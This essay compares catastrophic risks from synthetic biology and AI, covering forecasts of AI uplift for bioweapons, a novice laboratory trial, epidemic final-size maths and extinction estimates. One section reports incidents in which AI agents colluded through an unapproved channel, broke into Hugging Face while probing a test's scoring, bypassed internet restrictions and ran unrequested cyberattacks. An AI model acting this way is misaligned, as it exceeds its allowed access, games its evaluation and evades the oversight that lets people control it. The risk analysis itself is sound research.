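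Madhav and colleagues left out laboratory accidents and bioterrorism, so their table includes no risk from synthetic biology, but it is still useful for comparison. They estimate that two-thirds of the pandemics that kill a million people kill at least ten million, and about a tenth kill at least 100 million. An engineered virus that spread as easily as influenza could presumably kill as many. Their curve stops at 300 million deaths, well short of the 830 million that would make a global catastrophe, and they warn that its far end is very uncertain, because in a massive pandemic governments might respond much more forcefully than the model assumes, or society might collapse.

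### How much does AI add to the biological risk?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can answer difficult questions about biology, and many researchers worry that they could help a person with little training to make a dangerous pathogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey on this risk by the group behind the 2022 tournament. The organisers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

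The organisers then asked how the forecast would change if AI gained certain abilities. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the median expert thought the risk would rise to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, the median was 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% if society adopted two kinds of safeguard. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models under their own control and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden help, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to check their customers and orders. On these figures, safeguards could remove almost all the risk that AI added. However, the forecasters had to assume that the safeguards were in place, and the first would not cover a model that anybody can download and modify.

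Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast is right, the yearly risk should already be about 1.5%.

A later survey gives a reason to doubt this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes 77 forecasters' answers to a similar question after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. The two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that forecasters give the test less weight once a model has passed it than when they are asked to imagine that happening. The 77 forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running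 from 0.005% to 1%.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The new survey was part of a project to learn whether LLMs help people in a laboratory as much as they do on a written test. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

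Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Volunteers in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Those with AI often received wrong advice about which materials to order and, as beginners, may not have known enough to notice.

Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a small hindrance) to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further on average, and they reached 21 of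 the 22 tracked steps more often than the other group. The models of mid-2025 seem to have given novices a modest amount of help, and probably not an enormous amount.

The implications for the chance of an epidemic are less clear. The researchers provided a well-equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the volunteers did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A real attacker would have to do much more. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, more skill and better models, and it takes only one success to cause an outbreak. Even with nothing but the internet, five people managed the central tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

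The result surprised most of the forecasters. They had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and the virologists among them had expected 40%. After learning the true figure, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. So a fivefold difference in laboratory success would only about double the forecasters' estimate of the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

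### Newer models

AI companies have released several generations of models since the trial, and the main evidence about them comes from the companies. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), a report on the two models' abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic distinguishes between the ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and the ability to help with novel ones (CB-2), and it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

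This does not contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners, while Anthropic's warning is about people who already have money and expertise. Such people can tell good advice from bad, so they may gain more from the same model. The distinction between the two levels also matters for the severity curve. In the incomplete record of known weapons, most incidents killed few people. A novel pathogen might be no worse, but nobody could use that record to put an upper bound on its death toll.

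Anthropic's assessment is a judgement by the company that sells the model, and it includes neither a probability nor a death toll. The 5.2% figure comes from a trial with AI models that are now out of date, and no comparable trial with novices and the models of 2026 has appeared.

### Can AI cause serious harm by itself?

AI could also cause serious harm without a pathogen. In misuse, someone uses an AI system to do damage, for example by attacking the computers that run a country's power supply. In an accident, a system causes damage nobody intended because it fails or does something its operators did not foresee. Loss of control means a system keeps pursuing an aim against people's wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. These can overlap, for example if an attacker releases an AI system that then becomes impossible to stop.

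In 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) did things nobody had authorised. The largest took place in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably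 responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already made it public.

Other incidents were smaller. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations because the company had set up its cybersecurity tests wrongly. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 computer systems. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped a training run in September after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

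These incidents are good evidence that control can fail. Two leading developers tried to contain their systems and failed more than once. Breaking into another company's computers was useful for what the agents in the July attack were trying to do, so they did not need a wish to hurt anyone. Armstrong described the same pattern, on a vastly larger scale, in his example of an anti-virus program.

These incidents are poor evidence about mass death. The damage was to computer systems, nobody reported a death, and the developers shut the agents down. To kill a million people, an agent would need access to something that can kill on that scale, such as weapons or essential infrastructure. It would also have to carry on after people noticed, or do the damage before they could react. The incidents did not test either step. Since the agents were not trying to kill anyone, the absence of deaths is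 not evidence that people would have stopped them if they had been.

Researchers can measure some of the earlier steps. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With its cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. These rates are the closest thing AI has to the failure rates of pumps and valves that engineers use to estimate the risk of a reactor accident. But the engineers also know how a reactor's parts fit together, so they can calculate the chance that a broken valve leads to a release of radiation. Nobody has worked out in comparable detail how an unauthorised computer attack could lead to a million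 deaths.

### Does biology really go wrong more often?

The table below lists the available figures. They refer to different levels of harm, and only the first comes from a model that its authors could check against many past events.

| Event | Level of harm | Chance in one year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural respiratory pandemic | Over 80,000 deaths | 6.8% | Simulations by Madhav and colleagues |
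| Human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 0%, 0.8% or 1.6% | Zero, one or two events in 124 years |
| Human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | Median expert, 2025 |
| The same, if AI matches leading virologists | Over 100,000 deaths | 1.5% | Median expert, 2025 |
| Human-caused outbreak in 2028 | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | Median forecaster, after the Hong trial |
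| AI disaster without a pathogen | 100,000 deaths | Unknown | No past events |

If the median expert's estimate of 0.3% is right, a natural pandemic of roughly this size is more than twenty times as likely in any one year as a human-caused one. Biology's reputation for frequent disasters therefore comes mostly from natural pandemics. Synthetic biology shares that reputation because an engineered virus could spread through the population in the same ways, but most of what makes pandemics common, such as contact between people and wild animals, has nothing to do with engineering.

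Whether synthetic biology is more likely than AI to cause serious harm also depends on which of them gets the blame when both are involved. In the 2025 survey, AI that could match the virologists raised the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Someone who counts that increase as an AI risk would conclude that AI is four times as likely as unaided biology to kill more than 100,000 people, even before considering any other kind of AI disaster. Someone who counts every pathogen as biology would conclude that synthetic biology has a 1.5% yearly risk and that AI's is unknown. Both would be using the same forecast. (If the later median of 0.2% is nearer the truth, AI's contribution is too small to support either conclusion with much confidence.)

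If "going wrong" means losing control of something dangerous, AI may already go wrong more often than biology. Reported laboratory leaks have averaged about one every two years since 1901, while AI developers disclosed several unauthorised break-ins in 2026 alone. Both counts are incomplete, since Soviet officials hid the Sverdlovsk leak for thirteen years and AI companies have considerable control over what they reveal. Biology is clearly worse only in the number of people killed so far, and that record includes deaths from weapons and natural pathogens that did not involve modern genetic engineering.

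The absence of mass deaths from AI so far is very weak evidence of safety. Agents capable of attacks like the one in July have existed for perhaps a year or two. If the chance of a disaster were 50% a year, there would still be a one in four chance of getting through two years without one. Such a high risk is hard to believe for other reasons, but two years without a disaster can't rule it out. In biology, at the same yearly risk, a disaster would almost certainly have occurred during the 124 years on record.

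## Why would most biological disasters leave survivors?

An engineered virus that spread from person to person would probably stop spreading before it had infected everyone. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone an infected person meets can catch the disease, but as it spreads, more and more of them have already had it. Once the average case causes less than one new case, the epidemic shrinks and eventually dies out.

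Epidemiologists can estimate how many people escape in this way. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, trace the theory back to a paper that W.O. Kermack and A.G. McKendrick published in 1927. Suppose that each case infects R other people on average at the start, when nobody is immune, and that a share s of the population never catches the disease. The final-size equation is then

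s = exp(−R(1 − s))

where exp(−x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The reasoning behind it is short. A share 1 − s of the population catches the disease, and each of those people makes R infectious contacts, so the average person is on the receiving end of R(1 − s) of them. If the contacts fall at random, the chance that a particular person receives none is exp(−R(1 − s)). That chance has to equal s, the share of people who escape. For example, if R is 2 and 80% of people catch the disease, the average person receives 1.6 infectious contacts. The chance of receiving none is then exp(−1.6), or about 20%, which matches the 20% who escaped.

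The table gives the results for three values of R and a world population of 8.3 billion. The last column assumes that the disease kills half the people who catch it, which would make it many times deadlier than the 1918 influenza.

| R | Share never infected | People never infected | People alive afterwards if half of all cases die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 490 million | 4.4 billion |
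| 5 | 0.7% | 58 million | 4.2 billion |

Even if R were 5 and every infected person died, about as many people would escape infection by chance as now live in Italy.

The epidemic starts to shrink well before it reaches these totals, once a share 1 − 1/R of the population has caught the disease. Epidemiologists call this share the herd immunity threshold. When R is 3, the threshold is 67%, but 94% of the population eventually catches the disease, because the many people who are already infected at the threshold go on to infect others.

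The number of people who escape by luck falls quickly as R rises, and at a high enough R, too few would escape this way to ensure humanity's survival. Much of humanity's protection comes from factors the equation leaves out.

### Isolation, immunity and fear

The equation assumes even mixing, meaning that everyone who has not yet caught the disease faces the same risk of catching it. But people on remote islands, or in submarines for months at a time, may never be exposed, however fast the disease spreads elsewhere. If only 1% of humanity stayed out of reach for the whole epidemic, 83 million people would avoid infection, more than the equation predicts would escape by chance when R is 5.

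Some people may also be immune from the start. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) gives a version of the equation for this case. If R is 3 and half the population is already immune, only 29% of people catch the disease, compared with 94% if nobody is immune. If two-thirds are immune, there is no large epidemic. Older people's immunity helped in this way during the 1977 influenza pandemic, but such immunity can't be relied on against a pathogen that is new to everyone.

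Among people who are not immune, some are easier to infect than others. Those who are easier to infect tend to catch the disease early, and it then has to spread among people who are harder to infect. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (Bootsma, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that an epidemic can therefore reach its turning point with many more people still uninfected than the simple theory predicts. The paper also cites a model in which grouping people into households has the opposite effect. Both findings concern the turning point, and the final number of infections need not change by the same amount.

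The most important reason is probably that frightened people avoid contact with others. The usual derivation of the equation assumes that a person's chance of catching the disease from any one case stays the same throughout the epidemic, but *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that this is wrong if people change their habits when they see the disease spreading. If R is 3 and people halve their contacts from the beginning, R falls to 1.5 and the share who escape infection rises from 6% to 42%. If they cut their contacts by more than two-thirds, the epidemic shrinks. Governments have managed reductions of this size. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023) cites an estimate that simple measures in Wuhan and the rest of Hubei province may have cut the number of COVID-19 cases there by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

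The basic model, as *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* describes it, assumes that nobody dies of the disease, which can make it understate the danger. If everyone who caught the disease died, and the people still alive went on meeting as many others as before, the model would eventually leave no survivors, because with nobody recovering, infected people would make up a growing share of those still alive. That would require people to keep up their social lives while almost everyone they knew was dying. Some contact is hard to avoid, because people need food and the sick need care, but a very deadly epidemic would frighten people far more than COVID-19 did.

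### Has disease ever wiped out a species?

Disease has driven species extinct, but rarely. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that most of the known cases are amphibians. Among mammals they found one, a species of rat that lived on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, which Thorstad describes as the only confirmed case. Infections leave little trace in fossils, so other cases may have gone unrecognised. Still, a rat confined to one small island was much easier to wipe out than humans, who live on every continent.

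Diseases have come close to wiping out particular human populations. When Europeans brought several new diseases at once to native peoples of north-eastern America, who had no immunity to them, the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%, according to figures that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite. So no biological rule makes an epidemic stop after killing a quarter or half of a population. But survival also depends on how many people are left. A people of 10,000 that loses 98% of its members has 200 left and may not last as a community, while the same percentage loss across all of humanity would leave 166 million people.

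Larger societies have recovered from their worst epidemics. The plague of Justinian in the sixth century is thought to have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* takes the danger of engineered pandemics very seriously, nevertheless writes that regional death rates of 25% to 50% were not enough to bring down civilisation across a continent. He concludes that civilisation would probably survive similar death rates even if they were worldwide. That step is less secure than the history, since a worldwide plague would leave no untouched neighbours to trade with or learn from. (Whether a much smaller population would rebuild is a separate question from whether anyone would be alive.)

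Evolution is another reason why natural diseases rarely kill everyone. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly often gives them less time to infect others, so natural selection tends to work against the deadliest strains. Ord also argues that our species and others like it could not have survived as long as they have if the extinction risk from all natural causes had been above 0.1% a century. Neither argument applies well to a designed pathogen.

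A biological disaster could also kill people by destroying their food. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, an essay from the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, considers this much less dangerous than a disease that infects people. Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, farmers grow many different crops, and plant breeders can engineer resistant ones. According to the essay, existing methods could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive even if every crop vanished overnight. It also rejects the idea that an organism could make the air unbreathable, because the oxygen already in the atmosphere would last more than 1,000 years if all photosynthesis stopped.

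### Three attempts at a number

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the chance of extinction from biological weapons and dangerous research. They used three methods because the uncertainty was so great, and describe the results as first guesses that are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

The simplest method uses the answers to an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Nobody had checked beforehand how well the participants estimated probabilities, or corrected for the possibility that the more worried ones were more likely to answer.

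The next method starts from laboratory accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% a year that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States did a quarter of such research. That gave a chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction, which gives a chance of between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year.

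This calculation uses the two-factor formula, and its weak point is the conditional probability. The chance of a pandemic comes from a detailed study, but the conditional probability of 1 in 10,000 does not come from a study. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very conservative. If the true figure were 1 in 100, the risk would be a hundred times higher.

Their third method extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. Researchers have found that these roughly follow a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is about x^−0.5. An attack that kills ten times as many people is therefore about three times less likely. Extended far enough, the formula gives the chance that an attack kills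 at least 5 billion people:

(5 billion)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates that a biological attack has about a 14 in a million chance of killing more than five billion people. It assumes one attack a year and supposes that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down. The yearly risk of extinction is then about 1.4 in a million.

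The exponent for wars is −0.41, so about 0.01% of wars would kill at least 5 billion people. A new war begins roughly every two years. If biological weapons were responsible for a tenth of the wars that killed so many, and a tenth of those ended in extinction, the yearly risk would be about 0.5 in a million.

The table gives each result over a century.

| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Main guess |
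|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics | 2% | The participants' own judgement |
| Survey, natural pandemics | 0.05% | The participants' own judgement |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 1 in 10,000 pandemics is existential |
| Power law for terrorism | 0.014% | 1 in 10 attacks with 5 billion deaths ends in extinction |
| Power law for war | 0.005% | The same, for biological warfare |

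The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. The two conditional probabilities in the last column are also very different but compatible, because one applies to pandemics of any size and the other only to disasters that have already killed most of humanity.

### Why the power law may fail

The extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence. The biggest terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have injured a few thousand people, and 5 billion is about a million times as many. There is also no particular reason why one formula should describe both small and enormous attacks, since an attacker can poison a few dozen people directly, but only a contagious disease could kill billions.

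The formula also has no upper limit based on the world's population. It makes an attack that kills 20 billion people, more than twice the number alive, half as likely as one that kills 5 billion. A realistic curve would have to reach zero at 8.3 billion, and it might drop below the formula's curve long before that because the last people would be hard to reach.

The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of −0.6 instead of −0.5, the estimate for terrorism would be about nine times lower, and with −0.4 it would be about nine times higher. The assumption of one attack a year is also generous. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took it from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anybody. The formula assumes that every attack killed at least one person, so using only the fatal attack would make the estimate about forty times lower.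 Millett and Snyder-Beattie also sometimes treat casualties as deaths. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties was carried out by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but nearly all the people the cult harmed survived.

On the other hand, the true risk might be much higher. Past attackers did not have today's biotechnology, let alone that of 2080. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their conservative models leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build. A power law fitted to past data cannot include it. I am therefore not reassured by the low numbers in the table, but they are not good evidence of danger either.

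### Ord and his critic

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over roughly a century, far higher than the estimates from the laboratory and power-law methods. Thorstad examines Ord's argument step by step and finds it much too weak to support such a high figure.

In making his case, Ord notes that biotechnology is advancing fast, and that the cost of reading a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. He adds that dangerous pathogens have escaped even from laboratories with the strictest precautions. The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists. There is no evidence that it tried to make a pathogen that would threaten all of humanity, but a state might want one as a deterrent. Most importantly, as the tools become cheaper, more people can use them, which makes it more likely that one of them wants to destroy the world.

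Thorstad accepts many of these facts but denies that they lead to Ord's conclusion. Laboratory leaks might cause a pandemic like that of 1918, he says, but nobody thinks such a pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation for good. The largest death toll that Gryphon Scientific modelled was 80 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention another estimate of up to a billion deaths from the escape of a modified pathogen, which is still far from extinction. States that want a deterrent already have nuclear weapons, which, unlike pathogens, they can aim. As for amateurs, Thorstad cites researchers who expect any bioterrorist to use a second-rate pathogen and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest.

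He also accuses Ord of describing the Soviet programme selectively. According to an expert he quotes, twenty years of work did not give the Soviet Union a biological weapon that could have changed the outcome of a battle. This correction is fair, but its significance is limited, because a contagious weapon that infects both armies, though useless to a general, might still suit someone who wanted to kill everyone.

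Readers of Thorstad's essay raised two other objections. He had argued that if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times, nobody would expect even one existential catastrophe, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics needs more support. One reader replied that he should have imagined 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might be far deadlier than COVID-19. The same reader thought it unfair to demand evidence that amateur biology is dangerous, because Ord's estimate covers the coming decades and nobody can have data from 2085. Another reader partly agreed, but pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well, and that some trends, such as the number of laboratory accidents, can already be extrapolated.

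I think Thorstad is right about the gap in Ord's argument. Ord has a decent case for worrying that somebody will release a dangerous pathogen, but hardly any evidence that the resulting pandemic would kill everyone or ruin civilisation permanently. This weakens his argument for a risk of 1 in 30, but it doesn't show that the risk is as low as 1 in 30,000. Thorstad says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, but the researchers he quotes mainly describe which attacks are likely, which is compatible with a small chance of something much worse.

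*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, an essay from Coefficient Giving, falls somewhere between them. Its author works full-time on preventing biological catastrophes but has come to believe that biological threats, "even in exotic cases", are unlikely to cause human extinction directly. The essay attributes most of the existential risk to indirect routes, such as a virus that kills too many people for the survivors to rebuild industry, or an AI system that uses biological weapons as part of a takeover. If that is right, the case for a high estimate depends mostly on what happens after the pandemic, or on AI.

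### Attackers who want to kill everyone

Someone who wanted to kill everyone would not be bound by the trade-off between spread and deadliness that evolution usually produces. This is why *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* considers deliberate misuse much likelier to kill a large share of humanity than an accident by people who meant no harm. The essay attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised releases, because such programmes have had many accidents and the author thinks a government is about as unlikely to use a catastrophic biological weapon on purpose as to use a nuclear one. The author describes these figures as rough and based largely on intuition.

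Few people are known to have wanted to cause human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons expressly to cause it, and Ord says much the same. Thorstad says that research on the cult clearly shows this claim is false. The disagreement matters because Aum is the standard example of a group with trained scientists, money and a wish to end humanity. The other known examples are mainly fringe environmental groups that wrote in favour of extinction or something close to it but had no means of causing it.

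*The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* argues that after an attack that killed a million people, governments would impose surveillance and controls on a scale never seen before, making another attack much harder. Bioterrorism would therefore threaten humanity only if attackers became capable of a global catastrophe before anyone carried out a smaller attack of this kind. The article describes this as possible but not very likely. I find the argument persuasive for technologies that improve step by step, where less capable attackers would probably strike first. It is weaker for a contagious disease, because the same release could die out or spread around the world, so the first serious attack might also be the worst.

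A determined attacker can make a pathogen more dangerous, but loses control of it once the disease is spreading. People with warning could close borders, stay at home or move somewhere remote, and the attackers could not easily reach the last survivors. The attackers would also need food, transport and electricity like everyone else, and might well catch the disease themselves.

### Mirror bacteria

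Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, might escape several of these limits. If mirror cells can evade the immune system, they might do so in nearly everyone, so inherited resistance might protect very few people. The subject became prominent in December 2024, when Adamala and colleagues published a warning in *Science*.

The final-size equation assumes that people catch the disease from other people, so the epidemic fades as it runs out of people to infect. *The Four Pillars* (ASB, 2025) describes an extreme scenario where the equation would not apply, in which mirror bacteria infect people, animals and plants, survive in soil or dust, and perhaps spread around the world within several months. The danger would not fade when most people were dead, and keeping away from others would not be enough. People in a remote place would be safe only as long as the bacteria did not reach them.

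*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* notes that the scientists' report warns specifically about mirror bacteria that feed on organic matter, not mirror viruses. A virus needs its host's cells to multiply, and a mirror virus could not use ours because their molecules are mirror images of the ones it would need.

Coefficient Giving's *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* argues that existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household from mirror bacteria, a change from its author's earlier assumption that survival would require something like spacesuits and airlocks. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* describes creating mirror bacteria as the only well-intentioned project its author has heard of that could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and says that recent efforts have made scientists much less likely to finish it. It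 still assigns about 5% of the risk of the worst biological catastrophes to accidents by well-meaning researchers, in case there are similar projects that nobody has noticed.

It is far from certain that enough people could protect themselves in time. The essay on defences suggests that philanthropists might be able to buy protective equipment for tens of millions of people, including essential workers. That is less than 1% of humanity, so almost everyone would have to find protection some other way. People with protection would also need food, and the bacteria might be killing their crops.

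## Could a disaster with survivors still be an existential catastrophe?

A pandemic that left hundreds of millions of people alive could still ruin humanity's long-term prospects, but several more things would have to go wrong. States and industry would have to collapse almost everywhere. The survivors would then have to die out, stay at a pre-industrial level forever, or rebuild a world that was permanently much worse than ours. Each step has its own conditional probability. For a disaster of a stated size that leaves survivors, the chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe through collapse is

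P(collapse) × [P(no recovery | collapse) + P(recovery | collapse) × P(permanently worse world | recovery)]

where "no recovery" covers both dying out and never rebuilding.

### Would civilisation collapse?

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) studied part of this path in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, power, transport and effective government, failing together for more than six months.

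In Rodriguez's mildest scenario, a pandemic kills half of humanity but leaves roads, buildings and power stations undamaged. She expects at least some regions to keep their systems running, and most of the experts she consulted agreed. Others, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, think collapse is likely at this death toll or a lower one, because modern industries depend on one another across the world and keep little in reserve. One expert told Rodriguez that the economy might fail once 40% of people had died or stopped working, but she found no written source for that figure.

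A reader of her post argued that such a pandemic could not plausibly cause a collapse. Half as many people need half as much food, so the survivors could farm the best half of the land and run the best half of the power stations. The reader estimated that meeting their basic food and power needs would take about 2.5% of today's economic output. Another reader replied that workers might refuse to turn up while the disease was spreading, and doubted that soldiers could replace them. Fear of infection might even end cooperation in groups of more than about a hundred people. A pandemic would leave machines intact, but if fear kept workers away, the length of the outbreak could matter as much as the death toll.

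### Would the survivors die out?

Rodriguez considered two worse scenarios as well, and judged how likely each was to end in extinction within about a generation.

| Share of humanity dead | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
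| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe nuclear winter, biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

One reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 10% and thought it too high. Rodriguez puts the risk 10% to 20% higher in the last scenario than in the middle one, presumably in percentage points. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the disaster does no other damage.

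If civilization did collapse after half the population died, Rodriguez expects fighting over supplies to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. Those people would live on leftover stocks while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. In her post, she estimates that the stocks could feed billions of people for several months to a year. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published as *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, she gave a much shorter time for grain, a week or two after a 50% loss. The shorter figure would mean far more starvation, but probably not extinction, because between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming and she expects at least a tenth of them could continue.

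Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. If each of n groups independently has a chance q of dying out, the chance that they all do is q^n. With 800,000 people in 80 groups of 10,000, and a 90% chance that any one group dies out, the chance of extinction is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. If q is 99%, the chance of extinction rises to about 45%. Rodriguez considers 90% the most pessimistic figure she could believe for groups of that size.

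The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each group's fate is independent of the others'. If there were a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Rodriguez mentions a cold climate and widespread distrust as problems that many groups would share. A pathogen that survived in soil or animals could be a more serious shared problem, since people might encounter it wherever they settled.

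### How few people are enough?

Biologists call the smallest population that can sustain itself in the wild the minimum viable population. For humans, Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes, and in the interview she used a figure of about 300. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested 100 people living fairly close together, because groups of about seventy seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. A population below the minimum might still survive. Rodriguez notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

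These figures are mainly about inbreeding. As another reader pointed out, the usual definition also requires a population to survive natural disasters and runs of bad luck, which takes more people. This helps explain why Rodriguez expects extinction to become likely at thousands or tens of thousands of survivors, well above her minimum. The survivors would also have to find one another. She calculates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. That seems manageable, unless fear of infection made people avoid strangers for a whole generation.

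Island nations could improve the odds considerably. In the nuclear winter models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5–10°C in the Southern, so people could probably still farm in New Zealand and Australia. In a pandemic, the sea would give a government a border it could close before the virus arrived. New Zealand's population of about 5 million is 0.06% of humanity, but it is 5,000 times the upper end of Rodriguez's minimum. If the country stayed free of the disease, it would also keep its universities, farms and government, although it imports its cars and refined fuel. But it might struggle to cope with refugees, and if nearly all the survivors lived there, a single later disaster could kill them.

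A purpose-built refuge could be much smaller. If ten refuges each held 300 people and each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all ten failed would be about 0.1%. Each refuge would need seeds, tools and enough food to last until it was safe to leave, but it might never be safe if the pathogen persisted outside.

### Would they rebuild?

Farming began independently in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years, once the climate had settled after the last ice age. That suggests people would invent it again if they lost it. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it started only once, in Britain, and then spread. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain benefited from an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

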